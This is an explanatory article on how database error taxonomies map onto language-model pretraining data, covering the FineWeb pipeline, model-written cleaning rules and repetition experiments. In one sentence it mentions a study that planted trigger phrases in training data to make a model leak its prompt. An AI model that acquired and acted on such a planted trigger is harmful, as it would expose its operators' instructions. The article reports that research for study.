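# Database error taxonomies applied to language-model pretraining data: which errors change model behaviour

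## How databases classify errors, and how a pretraining corpus differs

Data cleaning means finding and removing errors and inconsistencies in stored records. It developed around business databases, where organisations search and add up records of customers, employees and payments to make decisions. For example, a customer listed twice gets two bills, and a parcel sent to an outdated address goes to the wrong house. Database researchers have sorted such errors into taxonomies, or ordered lists of error classes, so that engineers can write a test or a repair for each class.

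Developers of large language models gather web pages, books, computer code and other documents into a pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns to predict what comes next. Like customer lists, these corpora contain duplicates, outdated statements, garbled characters and false claims. Some of these errors change how the trained model behaves, while others have almost no effect. Database taxonomies provide terms for distinguishing these kinds of error, but they were designed for tables, and several of their definitions do not work for free text.

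### What cleaning is for

*Data Cleaning* (Rahm and Do, 2000) describes the problem in terms of the data warehouse, a central database that a company fills from many separate systems and uses for analysis. Duplicate or missing records produce misleading statistics, so the company cleans the data in a separate staging area before loading them.

Researchers usually define data quality as "fitness for use", a phrase that Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026) take from older work in *A Catalog of Data Errors*. Under this standard, the same record may be good enough for one purpose but not for another. A wrong birth date is harmless on a mailing label, for example, but can do serious harm in a hospital. In *A Rule Based Taxonomy of Dirty Data*, Li, Peng and Kennedy (2011) argued that cleaning every kind of error costs more than most companies can afford, so a company should rank its needs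 and clean in that order. In their example, a telephone company puts current and accurate records first, because customers read their statements online, and completeness last.

### Four taxonomies

A schema is the declared structure of a database: its tables, their columns, the values each column may hold and the links between tables. Rahm and Do call a problem schema-level if a better schema could have prevented it. For example, two employees can share a social security number only if the database doesn't require the numbers to be unique. Instance-level problems are errors in the data that no schema can prevent, such as the city name "Liipzig". Rahm and Do also divide each kind into problems within one source and problems that arise when a company merges several. In their merging example, one customer file lists Kristen Smith under number 11, and another lists Kris L. Smith, presumably the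 same woman, under number 493 at the same address. Number 24 belongs to Christian Smith in one file and to Christoph Smith in the other.

In *A Taxonomy of Dirty Data*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2003) classify errors using a tree of questions. They first ask whether a value is missing. If it is present, they ask whether it is wrong, and if it is right, whether it is still unusable, as with an ambiguous abbreviation or a measurement in an unexpected unit. Because each split is small, a reader can check that it covers every case. The tree ends in 33 types. A few describe events in the software, such as a "lost update", in which one user's change overwrites another's. Bhadauria and colleagues leave those out, reasoning that they can lead to errors but are not errors themselves.

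*A Taxonomy of Data Quality Problems* (Oliveira, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2005) lists 35 classes of problem, starting with those in a single value in a single row and moving up through columns, rows and tables to collections of separate databases. It lists a problem again at each level where it can occur, so fewer than 35 of the problems are distinct. Bhadauria and colleagues found one class, a value outside its permitted range, listed six times.

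Zogla, Meirane and Salna (2015), in *Analysis of Data Quality Problem Taxonomies*, tried these 35 classes on databases of the National Library of Latvia, including a catalogue of 4.1 million objects. Library staff could give a real or imagined example for almost every class, though they often confused similar ones, such as misspellings and syntax violations. Zogla and colleagues estimated that software alone could detect errors in 19 of the 35 classes and correct them in 7. Only a person could detect the errors in 12 classes, and only a person could correct those in 20.

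The taxonomies group errors differently and list different numbers of them (Li and colleagues reached 38), but they mostly agree on the individual error classes. *A Taxonomy of Dirty Time-Oriented Data* (Gschwandtner, Gärtner and colleagues, 2012) compares five taxonomies and finds that they list very similar basic errors, such as missing values, duplicates, contradictions, misspellings and mixed formats. The choice of taxonomy therefore matters little for a study of what errors do.

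In April 2026, Bhadauria and colleagues published their catalogue, which combined the older lists and formally defined each type of error. They sorted 35 types by how the error appears in the data. Six are missing data, 27 are incorrect data and two are redundant data. They also clarified terms such as "contradiction", which earlier authors had used both for duplicate records and for broken dependencies between columns.

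They define an error as a mismatch between what the database stores and the real-world value that it should represent. In symbols, let *t* be a row, *a* a column and *v* the value stored where they meet, and let *M* return the value that the real world requires. The entry is wrong when

*t.a.v* ≠ *M*(*t.a*)

A lot of suspicious data does not meet this test. Bhadauria and colleagues use the term "error indicator" for a pattern that may indicate an error but needs judgement to confirm, such as an outlier, a skewed sample or a broken rule. In their sample table, most salaries are between 40,000 and 80,000, and one outlier of 205,000 is correct.

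### Five faults in one table

An invented publisher keeps the staff list below. Its departments are 10 (editorial), 20 (sales) and 30 (accounts).

| Staff no. | Name | Job | Phone | Dept. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Helen Voss | Editor | 01632 960142 | 10 |
| 202 | H. Voss | Editor | 01632 960142 | 10 |
| 203 | Amara Osei | Sales assistant | 01632 960155 | 20 |
| 204 | Peter Lind | Accountant | 00000 000000 | 30 |
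| 205 | RenÃ© Caron | Designer | 01632 960178 | 10 |
| 206 | Tom Hale | Driver | 01632 960190 | 70 |

Rows 201 and 202 are duplicates that describe the same woman. Each value is acceptable on its own, so finding the error requires comparing the rows. Row 203 is outdated. It was correct until March, when Osei became sales manager. The zeros in row 204 are a disguised missing value, which a clerk entered because he or she had no number for Lind and the form did not allow a blank. In row 205, one program saved the name René in one character encoding and another program read it in a different one, which turned the "é" into two symbols. Row 206 contains a broken reference, since the publisher has no department 70.

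*A Survey of Data Quality Tools* (Barateiro and Galhardas, 2005) separates the errors that database software can block from those it cannot. A referential rule, which requires every department number to exist in the department list, would reject row 206. A rule that staff numbers must be unique would accept row 202, because Voss has two different numbers. A rule against blanks in the phone column led to the zeros. No standard rule would catch the error involving Osei's promotion.

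Bhadauria and colleagues class violated constraints as error indicators. In the staff list, for example, the broken reference could mean either that Hale's row contains a typing mistake or that the department list lacks a new department. If the clerk had typed 20, a department that exists but where Hale does not work, the software would have accepted it. Rahm and Do distinguish these two cases, classifying the first as a violated rule at the schema level and the second as a wrong reference at the instance level.

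### Pretraining, tokens and loss

A language model reads text as tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short sequence of characters that the model handles as one unit. During pretraining the model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that does come next and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability:

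loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual tokens slightly more probable. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

Developers also hold back some text from training. The loss on that text, called the validation loss, measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A validation loss of 2.61 means that the model gives the correct next token, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, a probability of about 7% on average (geometric mean).

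This procedure treats whatever token the corpus contains at each position as the correct answer, whether or not the text is true. If a page has "RenÃ©" instead of "René", the model is trained to predict "RenÃ©". Repeated text also gets more weight, because a sentence that appears on a thousand pages enters the sum a thousand times.

### Why the definition fits free text badly

Suppose the publisher puts its news on a website, and a page from May 2024 reads "Amara Osei, our sales assistant, will be at the Leeds book fair on Friday." Osei has since become sales manager. The old job title is an error in the staff table, because the column is meant to hold her current job. The web page is still a correct record of that day, although a model that learned only from this page would give the wrong answer about Osei's job now. The function *M* is supposed to return the one correct value, but for the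 page there is no single correct value.

Error types throughout the database catalogue are hard to apply to a pretraining corpus. A garbled "RenÃ©" is correct text on a page that teaches programmers about encoding faults, and a misspelling belongs in a novel whose narrator cannot spell. Bhadauria and colleagues include "semantically ambiguous data" among their 35 error types, for entries that could refer to more than one real-world thing, but such entries are ordinary in free text. Finding missing rows requires knowing which things the table should cover. Bhadauria and colleagues derive that set from the schema, but a web corpus has no schema and no list of what it should contain.

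Duplicates need a different definition in a pretraining corpus. The catalogue counts two database rows as duplicates if they describe the same real-world thing, however different their wording. By that definition, two newspapers' reports of the same fire would be duplicates, but for a model they are separate pieces of writing. Text researchers therefore compare wording as well as subject. An exact duplicate is an identical copy, a near-duplicate has small edits, and a semantic duplicate has the same meaning in other words or another language.

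Rules can expose an error in a table even when nobody knows the truth. In *Trends in Cleaning Relational Data*, Ilyas and Chu (2015) treat any data that break a declared rule as erroneous. One of their examples is a table of tax records with the rule that people who share a postal code live in the same state. Two records share the code 25813, but one lists the state as WA and the other as WV, so at least one of the two codes or two states must be wrong. The rule can be checked because the table has separate columns for codes and states. Ilyas and Chu add that much of the cleaning of text files happens after the files are converted into tables, a step that pretraining skips.

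Rahm and Do expected sources without a schema to have a high rate of errors, since little restricts what people can enter. A web corpus is such a source, and without a schema it also lacks the usual means of deciding what counts as an error. Zogla and colleagues had this problem on a small scale in the library's records, where some fields held ordinary sentences. They had to propose a new class, factual errors, with the example of a painting "located in the capital of France – London". They recommended checking a field for factual errors only after checking it for every other kind.

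No later taxonomy covers unstructured text. Bhadauria and colleagues restrict their catalogue to relational databases and leave text documents to future work. In September 2026, Nascimento and da Silva argued in *The Missing Pieces in Classic and Modern Data Error Classification* that the catalogue covers three types of error poorly: ambiguous abbreviations, entries that conflict with an outside reference list (the country code PT beside the name Spain), and units that differ between sources. They also leave unstructured data to future work. Anyone who applies these error classes to a pretraining corpus is therefore reasoning by analogy.

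Fitness for use applies to text better than the mismatch definition does. The use is now training a model, so a fault matters to the extent that it changes the trained model. A false sentence can therefore be harmless and a true one harmful, which sounds odd to a database engineer but follows directly from the training objective.

### Four kinds of outcome

"Changes the result" can mean several things, so studies that measure different outcomes can seem to contradict each other when they do not. One such outcome is general ability, which is how well a model performs across many tasks and kinds of text. Researchers measure it by validation loss and average scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

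Specific outputs are what the model produces for particular prompts, such as a wrong date for one event, a strange response to one phrase, or a passage copied word for word from the training data. The ability to reproduce training passages verbatim is called memorisation. An average over thousands of questions can completely hide a change in specific outputs.

Training stability concerns the training run itself, during which loss normally falls fairly smoothly. A loss spike is a brief jump followed by recovery, while divergence is a lasting rise. An unstable run can waste weeks of computing even if the developers rescue it and the finished model behaves normally.

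The remaining outcome is no measurable change, where researchers find no difference beyond ordinary variation. This result applies only to the amount of error, model size and tests they used. If a small amount of some error has no measurable effect on a model of one billion parameters, that is weak evidence about the effect of a larger amount, or about a model a hundred times the size.

### Three ways to show an effect

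In a controlled injection, researchers add a known amount of one error to the training data and compare the resulting model with one trained without it. If everything else stays the same, the difference between the two models is the effect of the error. Researchers can also vary the amount to see how the effect grows. However, injected errors may be cleaner or more evenly spread than errors on the web. Pretraining is also expensive, so most such experiments are small.

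Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the computation needed by combining ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OLMo 2, a model family with openly available training data, on 210 billion tokens. Their comparison model had the same architecture and random starting values, and it was trained on the same batches of text in the same order, apart from the experimental changes. Those changes affected 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. One experiment inserted descriptions of fictional entities, another the answers to benchmark questions, and another trigger phrases meant to make the model leak its prompt. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had each used a separate run, and all five reproduced the earlier findings.

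The changes altered specific outputs but barely affected general ability or training stability. The comparison model finished with a validation loss of 2.6088, and the altered model with 2.6100. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the changes, they scored 55.51% and 55.15%, a gap smaller than the sampling error of a test that size. The altered model's training loss showed no significant spikes. But the model had learned the planted material well enough to answer a quarter of the test questions about entities invented for the experiment.

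The nearly equal losses do not prove that 1.8% of bad data is harmless, because about 1.5 billion of the 3.7 billion altered tokens were ordinary text that replaced other ordinary text from the same source. Researchers also cannot tell from a shared validation loss which of ten changes affected it, or whether two cancelled out. The method is therefore much better suited to studying specific outputs, where each experiment has its own test, than general ability.

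The method also depends on the experiments not affecting each other's outcomes. If *Yᵢ(S)* is the outcome of experiment *i* in a run that contains the set of experiments *S*, independence requires that *Yᵢ*({*i*}) and *Yᵢ*({*i*} ∪ *T*) have the same distribution for every set *T* of other experiments. Testing every combination would take more training runs than the method saves, so Bordt and Pawelczyk used a check that needs less compute. They continued training a partly trained model for a few steps, replacing about 1% of the text with material from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of the others. They repeated this for each experiment.

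The researchers found no significant interactions between the experiments, although the check did not suit one of the ten, which tested word-for-word completion of unseen texts. The check can detect interactions between related tasks, at least over a short stretch of training. When they trained on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 percentage points, an interaction they had expected. Two injected errors that both damaged arithmetic, for example, would therefore be poor candidates for the same run.

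Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the run with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and the effects generally grew with model size. A sound experiment that finds no effect in a small model may therefore miss one that would appear in a larger model.

In an ablation, researchers change one step of a working data pipeline, such as a quality filter or deduplication (the removal of duplicates), retrain the model and compare the results. This tests real errors in their natural proportions, which are what a developer choosing a pipeline needs to know about. However, it attributes effects to causes less precisely, because a filter that discards garbled pages also discards sound pages that look similar and shifts the balance of topics in what remains. An ablation can show that the step helps or harms a model at the tested scale, but not, by itself, which error class was responsible.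 Bordt and Pawelczyk also point out that studies of data mixtures usually aim at average benchmark scores, which leaves specific outputs largely unexamined.

Tracing starts from an odd output, such as a strange phrase or an obsolete fact that a model keeps producing, and involves searching the training data for text the model could have learned it from. Finding such text doesn't prove that removing it would remove the output, because other documents may carry the same content in other words. To prove that, researchers have to retrain without the suspect text. Traditional attribution methods retrained tens to thousands of models on different selections of the data, while newer ones use a single trained model to approximate the influence of individual passages. Tracing also requires access to the corpus, which most commercial developers keep private. However, it can be used on models far larger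 than any that researchers could afford to train for an experiment, and it can reveal errors that nobody would have thought to inject.

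## Which table errors reappear in web text: the FineWeb pipeline

Developers clean a pretraining corpus with a pipeline, a series of programs that each remove or edit some of the text. FineWeb is a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens of English web text, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024 with the code used to clean it. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues explain each step and report ablations on models of 1.71 billion parameters. Their account lets readers work out which database errors such a pipeline would catch.

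FineWeb is built from 96 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, an organisation that has published them since 2007. Suppose one snapshot contains a 200-word news article from the invented publisher's website. It announces that Amara Osei, "our sales assistant", will be at the Leeds book fair with the designer "RenÃ© Caron", and it ends with an email address. An encoding fault has garbled the name "René", and the job title is outdated because Osei is now sales manager.

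### From web page to plain text

The first program checks the page's address against a blocklist of adult sites, which does not include the publisher's site. The next extracts the text. Common Crawl supplies each page as both HTML and plain text, but the plain text keeps a lot of menu text and other boilerplate. Penedo and colleagues therefore used trafilatura, an open-source program, to extract the text from the HTML, and models trained on that text performed better.

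A small classifier then estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the pipeline keeps the page if the score is at least 0.65. About 40% of all documents pass, according to *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which describes a successor corpus for other languages.

### Rules about form

The next rules come from MassiveText, the corpus used to train DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists the quality rules in full. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, averaging 3 to 10 characters each. It must have fewer than one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words. Fewer than 90% of its lines may start with a bullet point, and fewer than 30% may end in an ellipsis. More than 80% of its words must contain a letter, and at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" must appear. Other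 rules remove pages that repeat too many lines or phrases.

The article about Osei passes. "RenÃ©" contains letters, so it counts as an ordinary word. The publisher's staff list would fail on a page of its own, because about half of its words are numbers and it contains none of the eight common words. The rules test whether a page looks like normal prose and don't check whether its contents are correct, so a staff list with no errors would fail for the same reasons.

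Developers still use these thresholds. *FLUX* (2026) describes a newer pipeline that keeps them and adds others, such as limits on the share of digits (15% of characters) and on unclosed brackets. Errors introduced by scanning documents need other tests. The pipeline in *The German Commons* (2025) rejects a document if more than 20% of its words look like fragments, meaning one or two letters that do not form a common word, or if its ratio of oddly capitalised words exceeds 10%. A document with one garbled name in 200 words would be far below both limits.

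FineWeb also uses rules from C4, an older Google corpus. Some delete lines that mention JavaScript or a cookie policy. Others remove pages that are very short, contain a curly bracket or include "lorem ipsum", designers' placeholder text. Curly brackets are common in code, and according to FineWeb's documentation, its filters have probably left little code in the corpus. Penedo and colleagues left out C4's rule against lines that don't end in punctuation, because it alone removed about 30% of tokens.

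To find more filtering rules, *FineWeb* measured over 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of one snapshot and looked for values more common in the worse one. This gave 16 candidate rules, of which it kept the three that raised benchmark scores most. These rules remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if too much of its text is in repeated lines. The paper's main text gives the limit for repeated lines as 10% of characters, but its appendix gives 1%, and the code notes for Hugging Face's *FineWeb 2* also give 1% as the original setting. Together the three rules raised the average benchmark score by about 1% in models trained on 28 billion tokens.

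No database taxonomy lists short lines as an error. Penedo and colleagues filtered out pages with many short lines because models did better when trained without those pages, which is a direct application of fitness for use.

### Duplicates and personal data

To find duplicates, Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a method that detects similar wording without comparing every pair of pages in full. The program splits each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages agree on any one number with probability *s*, the share of five-word runs that they have in common. The program counts them as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

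1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

Two pages that share 70% of their runs have a 56% chance of a match, and two that share 85% have a 98.8% chance. If two pages each match a third, all three form one cluster, even if the first two do not match each other. The program keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster.

A database engineer who merges two records of one customer tries to keep the correct and current values, but MinHash deduplication chooses which copy to keep without checking either. If a snapshot contains two copies of the Osei article, one with her old title and one with her new one, MinHash may well discard the newer copy. The FineWeb pipeline deduplicates each snapshot separately, which produced better models than deduplicating all 96 together, so both versions can survive if they are in different snapshots.

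The last step uses text patterns to find and anonymise email addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet). It does not cover names or phone numbers. This step has no real counterpart among the database error classes, because a correct email address can still be something a model should not learn.

| Step | Main rule | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| URL filter | Remove addresses on a blocklist | No separate figure |
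| Text extraction | Keep the main text of the HTML page | No separate figure |
| Language identification | Keep pages that score at least 0.65 for English | Removes about 60% of documents |
| MassiveText rules | Remove unusual or repetitive pages | About 36 trillion tokens left |
| Deduplication | Keep one page per cluster in each snapshot | About 20 trillion tokens left |
| C4 rules | Remove certain lines and pages | Removes about 7% of tokens |
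| FineWeb's own rules | Remove pages by punctuation, repeated lines and line length | Removes about 22%; 15 trillion tokens left |
| Personal data | Anonymise email and IP addresses | Edits text but removes no pages |

The two token percentages come from tests on one snapshot. The table follows the order of the experiments, while FineWeb's documentation lists deduplication after all the quality rules. In either order, the publisher's page enters the corpus without its email address but still with "RenÃ©" and the old job title.

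### What changes in other languages

FineWeb2 starts from the 60% of documents that failed the English test and covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. Penedo and colleagues tested its steps on nine languages, with models of 1.46 billion parameters. Fixed thresholds work badly across languages because, for example, Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more. They therefore set each language's thresholds from its own statistics, after training 207 models to compare ways of doing so.

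Wrong language labels seriously affect small languages. If a rare language resembles a common one, even a low error rate on the common language can fill the rare one's corpus with misfiled pages, which sometimes make up more than 90% of it. For about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the words typical of the language. Penedo and colleagues filtered these corpora with lists of such words. In database terms, the language label is a column with a wrong value, and the word list is a rule that can detect it.

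The code notes describe two repairs that are not listed for the English pipeline. A program called FTFY fixes encoding faults and could turn "RenÃ©" back into "René", and other code fixes tables that the extraction program damaged. Hugging Face also dropped the C4 rules, which seemed to make the multilingual models worse.

FineWeb2 uses the number of duplicates as evidence of a page's quality, which would be odd in a customer database. Its pipeline removes near-duplicates across all snapshots of a language but records how many copies each page had. It then repeats some pages up to ten times. Pages with no copies and pages with very many appear only once, because the quality rules rejected an unusually large share of both.

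### How the database classes carry over

| Database error class | Counterpart in web text | Step that acts on it | Does the step catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate rows | Copied pages and repeated lines | MinHash and repetition rules | Mostly, but not the same content in new words |
| Wrong character encoding | Garbled characters such as "RenÃ©" | FTFY in FineWeb2 | Partly |
| Misspelling | Typing and scanning mistakes | Word-fragment rules in some pipelines | Only in badly damaged documents |
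| Wrong category value | Page filed under the wrong language | Language classifier and word lists | Mostly |
| Disguised missing value | Dummy text and empty template pages | "Lorem ipsum" and length rules | Partly |
| Missing value | Text without its source or date | None | No |
| Broken reference | Token that the corpus hardly ever contains | None | No |
| Outdated value | Old page about something that has changed | None | No |
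| False or contradictory value | False claim, or pages that disagree | None | No |
| Type or key violation | None in prose | None | Does not apply |

Duplicates and encoding faults take almost the same form in web text as in tables. Pipelines handle these errors best, probably because a program can detect both from the characters alone.

Prose has no columns to leave blank, but it can still have missing values when a page's source and date are lost. FineWeb stores the web address and crawl date in fields separate from the text. If a developer trains only on the text field, the model can tell a medical journal from a joke site only by the writing. Even the stored date is only when Common Crawl collected the page, which may be years after it was written.

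Broken references also take a different form in web text. In the publisher's staff list, Tom Hale is assigned to department 70, which does not exist. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of numbered tokens, which developers often take from an earlier project. Penedo and colleagues, for instance, used the one made for OpenAI's GPT-2. If the new corpus hardly ever contains a token, the model has a number for it but learns almost nothing about it. A filter that checks pages one at a time cannot find this fault, because the mismatch is between the vocabulary and the whole corpus.

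Type violations (values of the wrong kind, such as a word in a date column) and key violations (repeated identifiers that should be unique) do not reappear in web text. They could occur in FineWeb's files, which have typed fields and an identifier for each page, but the model is not trained on those fields.

### No standard step checks truth or age

All the steps above work on addresses, characters, words and lines. Many newer pipelines add a classifier that rates content, but usually for usefulness. To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They trained a classifier on most of these scores and kept the pages it rated 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57% on the ARC science questions, compared with 46% for one trained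 on FineWeb.

The scoring instructions given to Llama 3 award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but not for accuracy, so a clear explanation with a wrong date could receive full marks. *Blu-WERP* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) describes another pipeline that ends with a classifier. Of the four classifiers compared on one-billion-parameter models, the best was one that favours documents resembling benchmark material. The paper describes no step that checks facts or dates.

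The FineWeb pipeline cannot reject the Osei article as outdated because it has neither a reference list of current facts nor a rule against correct reports from earlier years.

### A list of faults written by a model

People wrote FineWeb's rules after looking at data and testing ideas. In March 2026, Mi, Shan and colleagues gave much of this work to language models in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*. Their system, DataEvolve, processed eight categories of academic web text, such as medicine and mathematics, from the public corpus Nemotron-CC.

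DataEvolve runs for 30 rounds in each category. One model reads 100 sample documents and adds any new quality issues to a running list. A second uses the list to write cleaning instructions, and a third applies them to 500 documents. A fourth compares 50 of the cleaned documents with their originals, scores the results from 1 to 10 and explains what went wrong. The second model then revises the best instructions so far. After the last round, the third model uses the highest-scoring instructions to clean the entire category.

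Mi and colleagues print the final instructions for medicine and mathematics in full. These overlap considerably with the database classes, covering duplicates, misspellings, stray symbols and incomplete tables. They also cover broken references in a form much closer to the original meaning, such as a citation marker "[1]" with no matching entry or a mention of a missing figure. Other items, including advertising, greetings and slang, do not belong in a database taxonomy. Type and key violations are absent, as expected.

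The medical instructions go further than FineWeb by requiring the cleaning model to delete unsupported claims or soften them with words like "may". The rule checks whether a claim has a stated source, so the model could delete a true claim that lacks a citation and keep a false one that has one. The model also applied the rule inconsistently. In one printed example, it left unchanged an unsourced sentence that names three African lakes as the main sources of a disease.

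The instructions for mathematics forbid changing the substance of an argument. One raw example contains two answers to the same question, which place the maximum of a function at *x* = 1/√(2*n* + 1) and at *x* = 1/√(*n* + 1). The first is right, but the second leaves out a factor of 2 in the derivative. None of the instructions requires checking one answer against the other.

Neither set of instructions has a rule about outdated statements. Under the medical instructions, the model also deletes upload dates and authors' names, which a reader could use to judge how old or reliable a text is. This cleaning leaves the text without source labels, an error that a database engineer would try to prevent.

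The cleaning reduced 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. Mi and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of each version, and the average score on 18 benchmarks rose from 40.17 to 44.13. When the data was cleaned with lower-rated instructions from the same process, the average was only 41.20. The gains were largest on tests of knowledge. The score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, rose from 27.49 to 46.13. The score on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model continues descriptions of everyday activities, fell from 65.32 to 62.21, perhaps because cleaning removed informal language. Because all the repairs were made together, these changes can't be attributed to any one error class.

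### A taxonomy built for training data

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on code-writing models and sorts training-data faults into 13 types, in two groups. The first group covers the code itself, which may be incorrect, insecure or out of date. The second covers other text and the corpus as a whole, with problems such as redundancy, too much of one programming language, or benchmark questions that have leaked into the training data.

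The second group extends the database idea of an error, since a leaked benchmark question can be correct and each file in an unbalanced corpus may be flawless. Bhadauria and colleagues would call a skewed sample an error indicator, but He and colleagues count "distributional bias" as a quality issue itself, because a model learns from the proportions of its data as well as from individual documents.

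Some error classes that disappear in prose reappear in the first group. Code has formal rules, so a program can detect a wrong data type or a reference to a function that does not exist. Age is also easier to check in code. He and colleagues give the example of `urllib2`, a Python 2 module that Python 3 no longer includes. A training file that uses it was correct when written, like the article about Osei. An engineer can show that the file is now out of date by running it in Python 3, but no such test exists for a job title on a news page.

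He et al. also describe 12 recurring relationships between faults in training data and faults in generated code. The evidence for many of them is weaker than a controlled experiment that injected faults would provide, because few of the studies changed one property of the data while keeping the model and its settings fixed.

### What frontier laboratories disclose

Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, also rely on web text, and OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Their raw data almost certainly contain the same duplicates, garbled characters and old pages. It is much harder to establish how many of these errors remain after cleaning. In 2024, Penedo and colleagues wrote that developers often treat their methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". Meta and Mistral let anyone download the parameters of Llama 3 and Mixtral, but they did not release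 the pretraining data and published little documentation of it.

Earlier disclosures suggest the basic methods are similar. In 2020, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 with a classifier trained on text the company considered good, and removed near-duplicates with MinHash. DeepMind published the MassiveText rules that FineWeb later adopted, and Meta used a classifier for educational content when preparing Llama 3. As Penedo and colleagues summarise them, none of these methods checks whether text is true or how old it is.

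The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but the summary can name a corpus's sources without giving their error rates. Developers of current frontier models largely do not disclose their filter thresholds, the share of text removed at each step, or the number of errors left behind. He et al. point out that when developers keep the origins of their data secret, outsiders cannot reliably trace a faulty output to the text that may have caused it.

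## Repeated documents and the loss of general ability

FineWeb's pipeline checks for duplicates only within each snapshot of the web, so a page that stays online for years can enter the corpus many times. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb2. Deduplicating the whole collection would have left 58 million, so each article appeared about twice on average.

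Two copies of a news article probably don't harm a model. Experiments have found serious damage from repetition only when a model sees certain amounts of text a certain number of times.

### One tenth of the training text

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (June 2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues added exact duplicates to training data in a controlled experiment. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. In each run with repeats, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents that each appeared *R* times, scattered at random through the run.

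If *T* is the total number of training tokens and a tenth of them come from a pool repeated *R* times, the pool contains 0.1*T*/*R* tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio in such studies, the 344M model is trained on 6.9 billion tokens, of which 688 million come from the pool. These could be 10 passes over a pool of 69 million tokens or 1,000 passes over a pool of 0.69 million. Total compute and the share of repeated text are the same in both cases, and only the pool size and the number of passes differ.

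Validation loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. Across 25 combinations of model size and training length, the worst setting raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2% over a run without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. Repeating a large pool a few times or a tiny pool thousands of times usually did less damage. The 34M model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, and the 344M model with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. Varying the training length from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter hardly moved the peak.

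Chudnovsky and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much the loss varies by chance. Their evidence for the peak is that it recurs across the 25 combinations. They used one architecture and one corpus and did not vary the 10% share.

### What a small rise in loss costs

A 3% rise in loss sounds minor, but removing it by training a larger model on more text can be expensive. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore converted the damage into compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. This is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. They fitted a curve to six runs without repeats, one for each model size:

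*L*(*C*) = 2.365 + 664,700 × *C*^(−0.317)

Here *L* is validation loss and *C* is compute. The constant 2.365 is the estimated floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. For any loss *L*, the curve also gives *C*\*(*L*), the compute that a clean run would need to reach it. The compute-equivalent loss is the share of compute that the repeats in effect wasted:

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − *C*\*(*L*) / *C*(actual)

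The worst 344M run had the same loss as a clean run with 67% of its compute, which is a compute-equivalent loss of 0.33. The 344M model uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. According to the curve, a clean run with that much compute reaches a loss of about 2.93, and one with 67% of it reaches about 3.01. The difference is only 2.6% of the total loss, but most of the total is the floor, which no amount of compute can remove. The part above the floor is 0.56 with full compute and 0.64 with 67%, a difference of about 14%. That part shrinks slowly as compute grows, so reducing it from 0.64 to 0.56 takes about 50% more compute.

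The 33% loss of efficiency means that the repeats made the model learn less from the other 90% of its text. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the loss would have been about 10%, the share of compute used on them.

It is more certain that the peak exists than that the exact percentages are right. The curve has three constants and is based on six runs, and a 1% error in a run's distance from the floor changes the estimate of equivalent compute by about 3%. Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the percentages as point estimates.

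### Larger models, fewer repeats

The number of repeats that did the most damage fell steadily as models grew. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted it with a power law, where *N* is the number of parameters:

*R*(peak) = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × *N*^(−0.96)

The exponent is close to −1, so a model with twice as many parameters has its peak at about half as many repeats. The table applies the law at 20 tokens per parameter. Its last two rows are extrapolations far beyond the models in the experiment.

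| Parameters | Repeats at the peak | Tokens in the repeated pool | Worst compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 1,360 | 50,000 | 0.19 |
| 93 million | 517 | 360,000 | 0.21 |
| 153 million | 321 | 950,000 | 0.26 |
| 344 million | 147 | 4.7 million | 0.33 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 1.7 billion | Not measured |
| 62 billion | 1 | 124 billion | Not measured |

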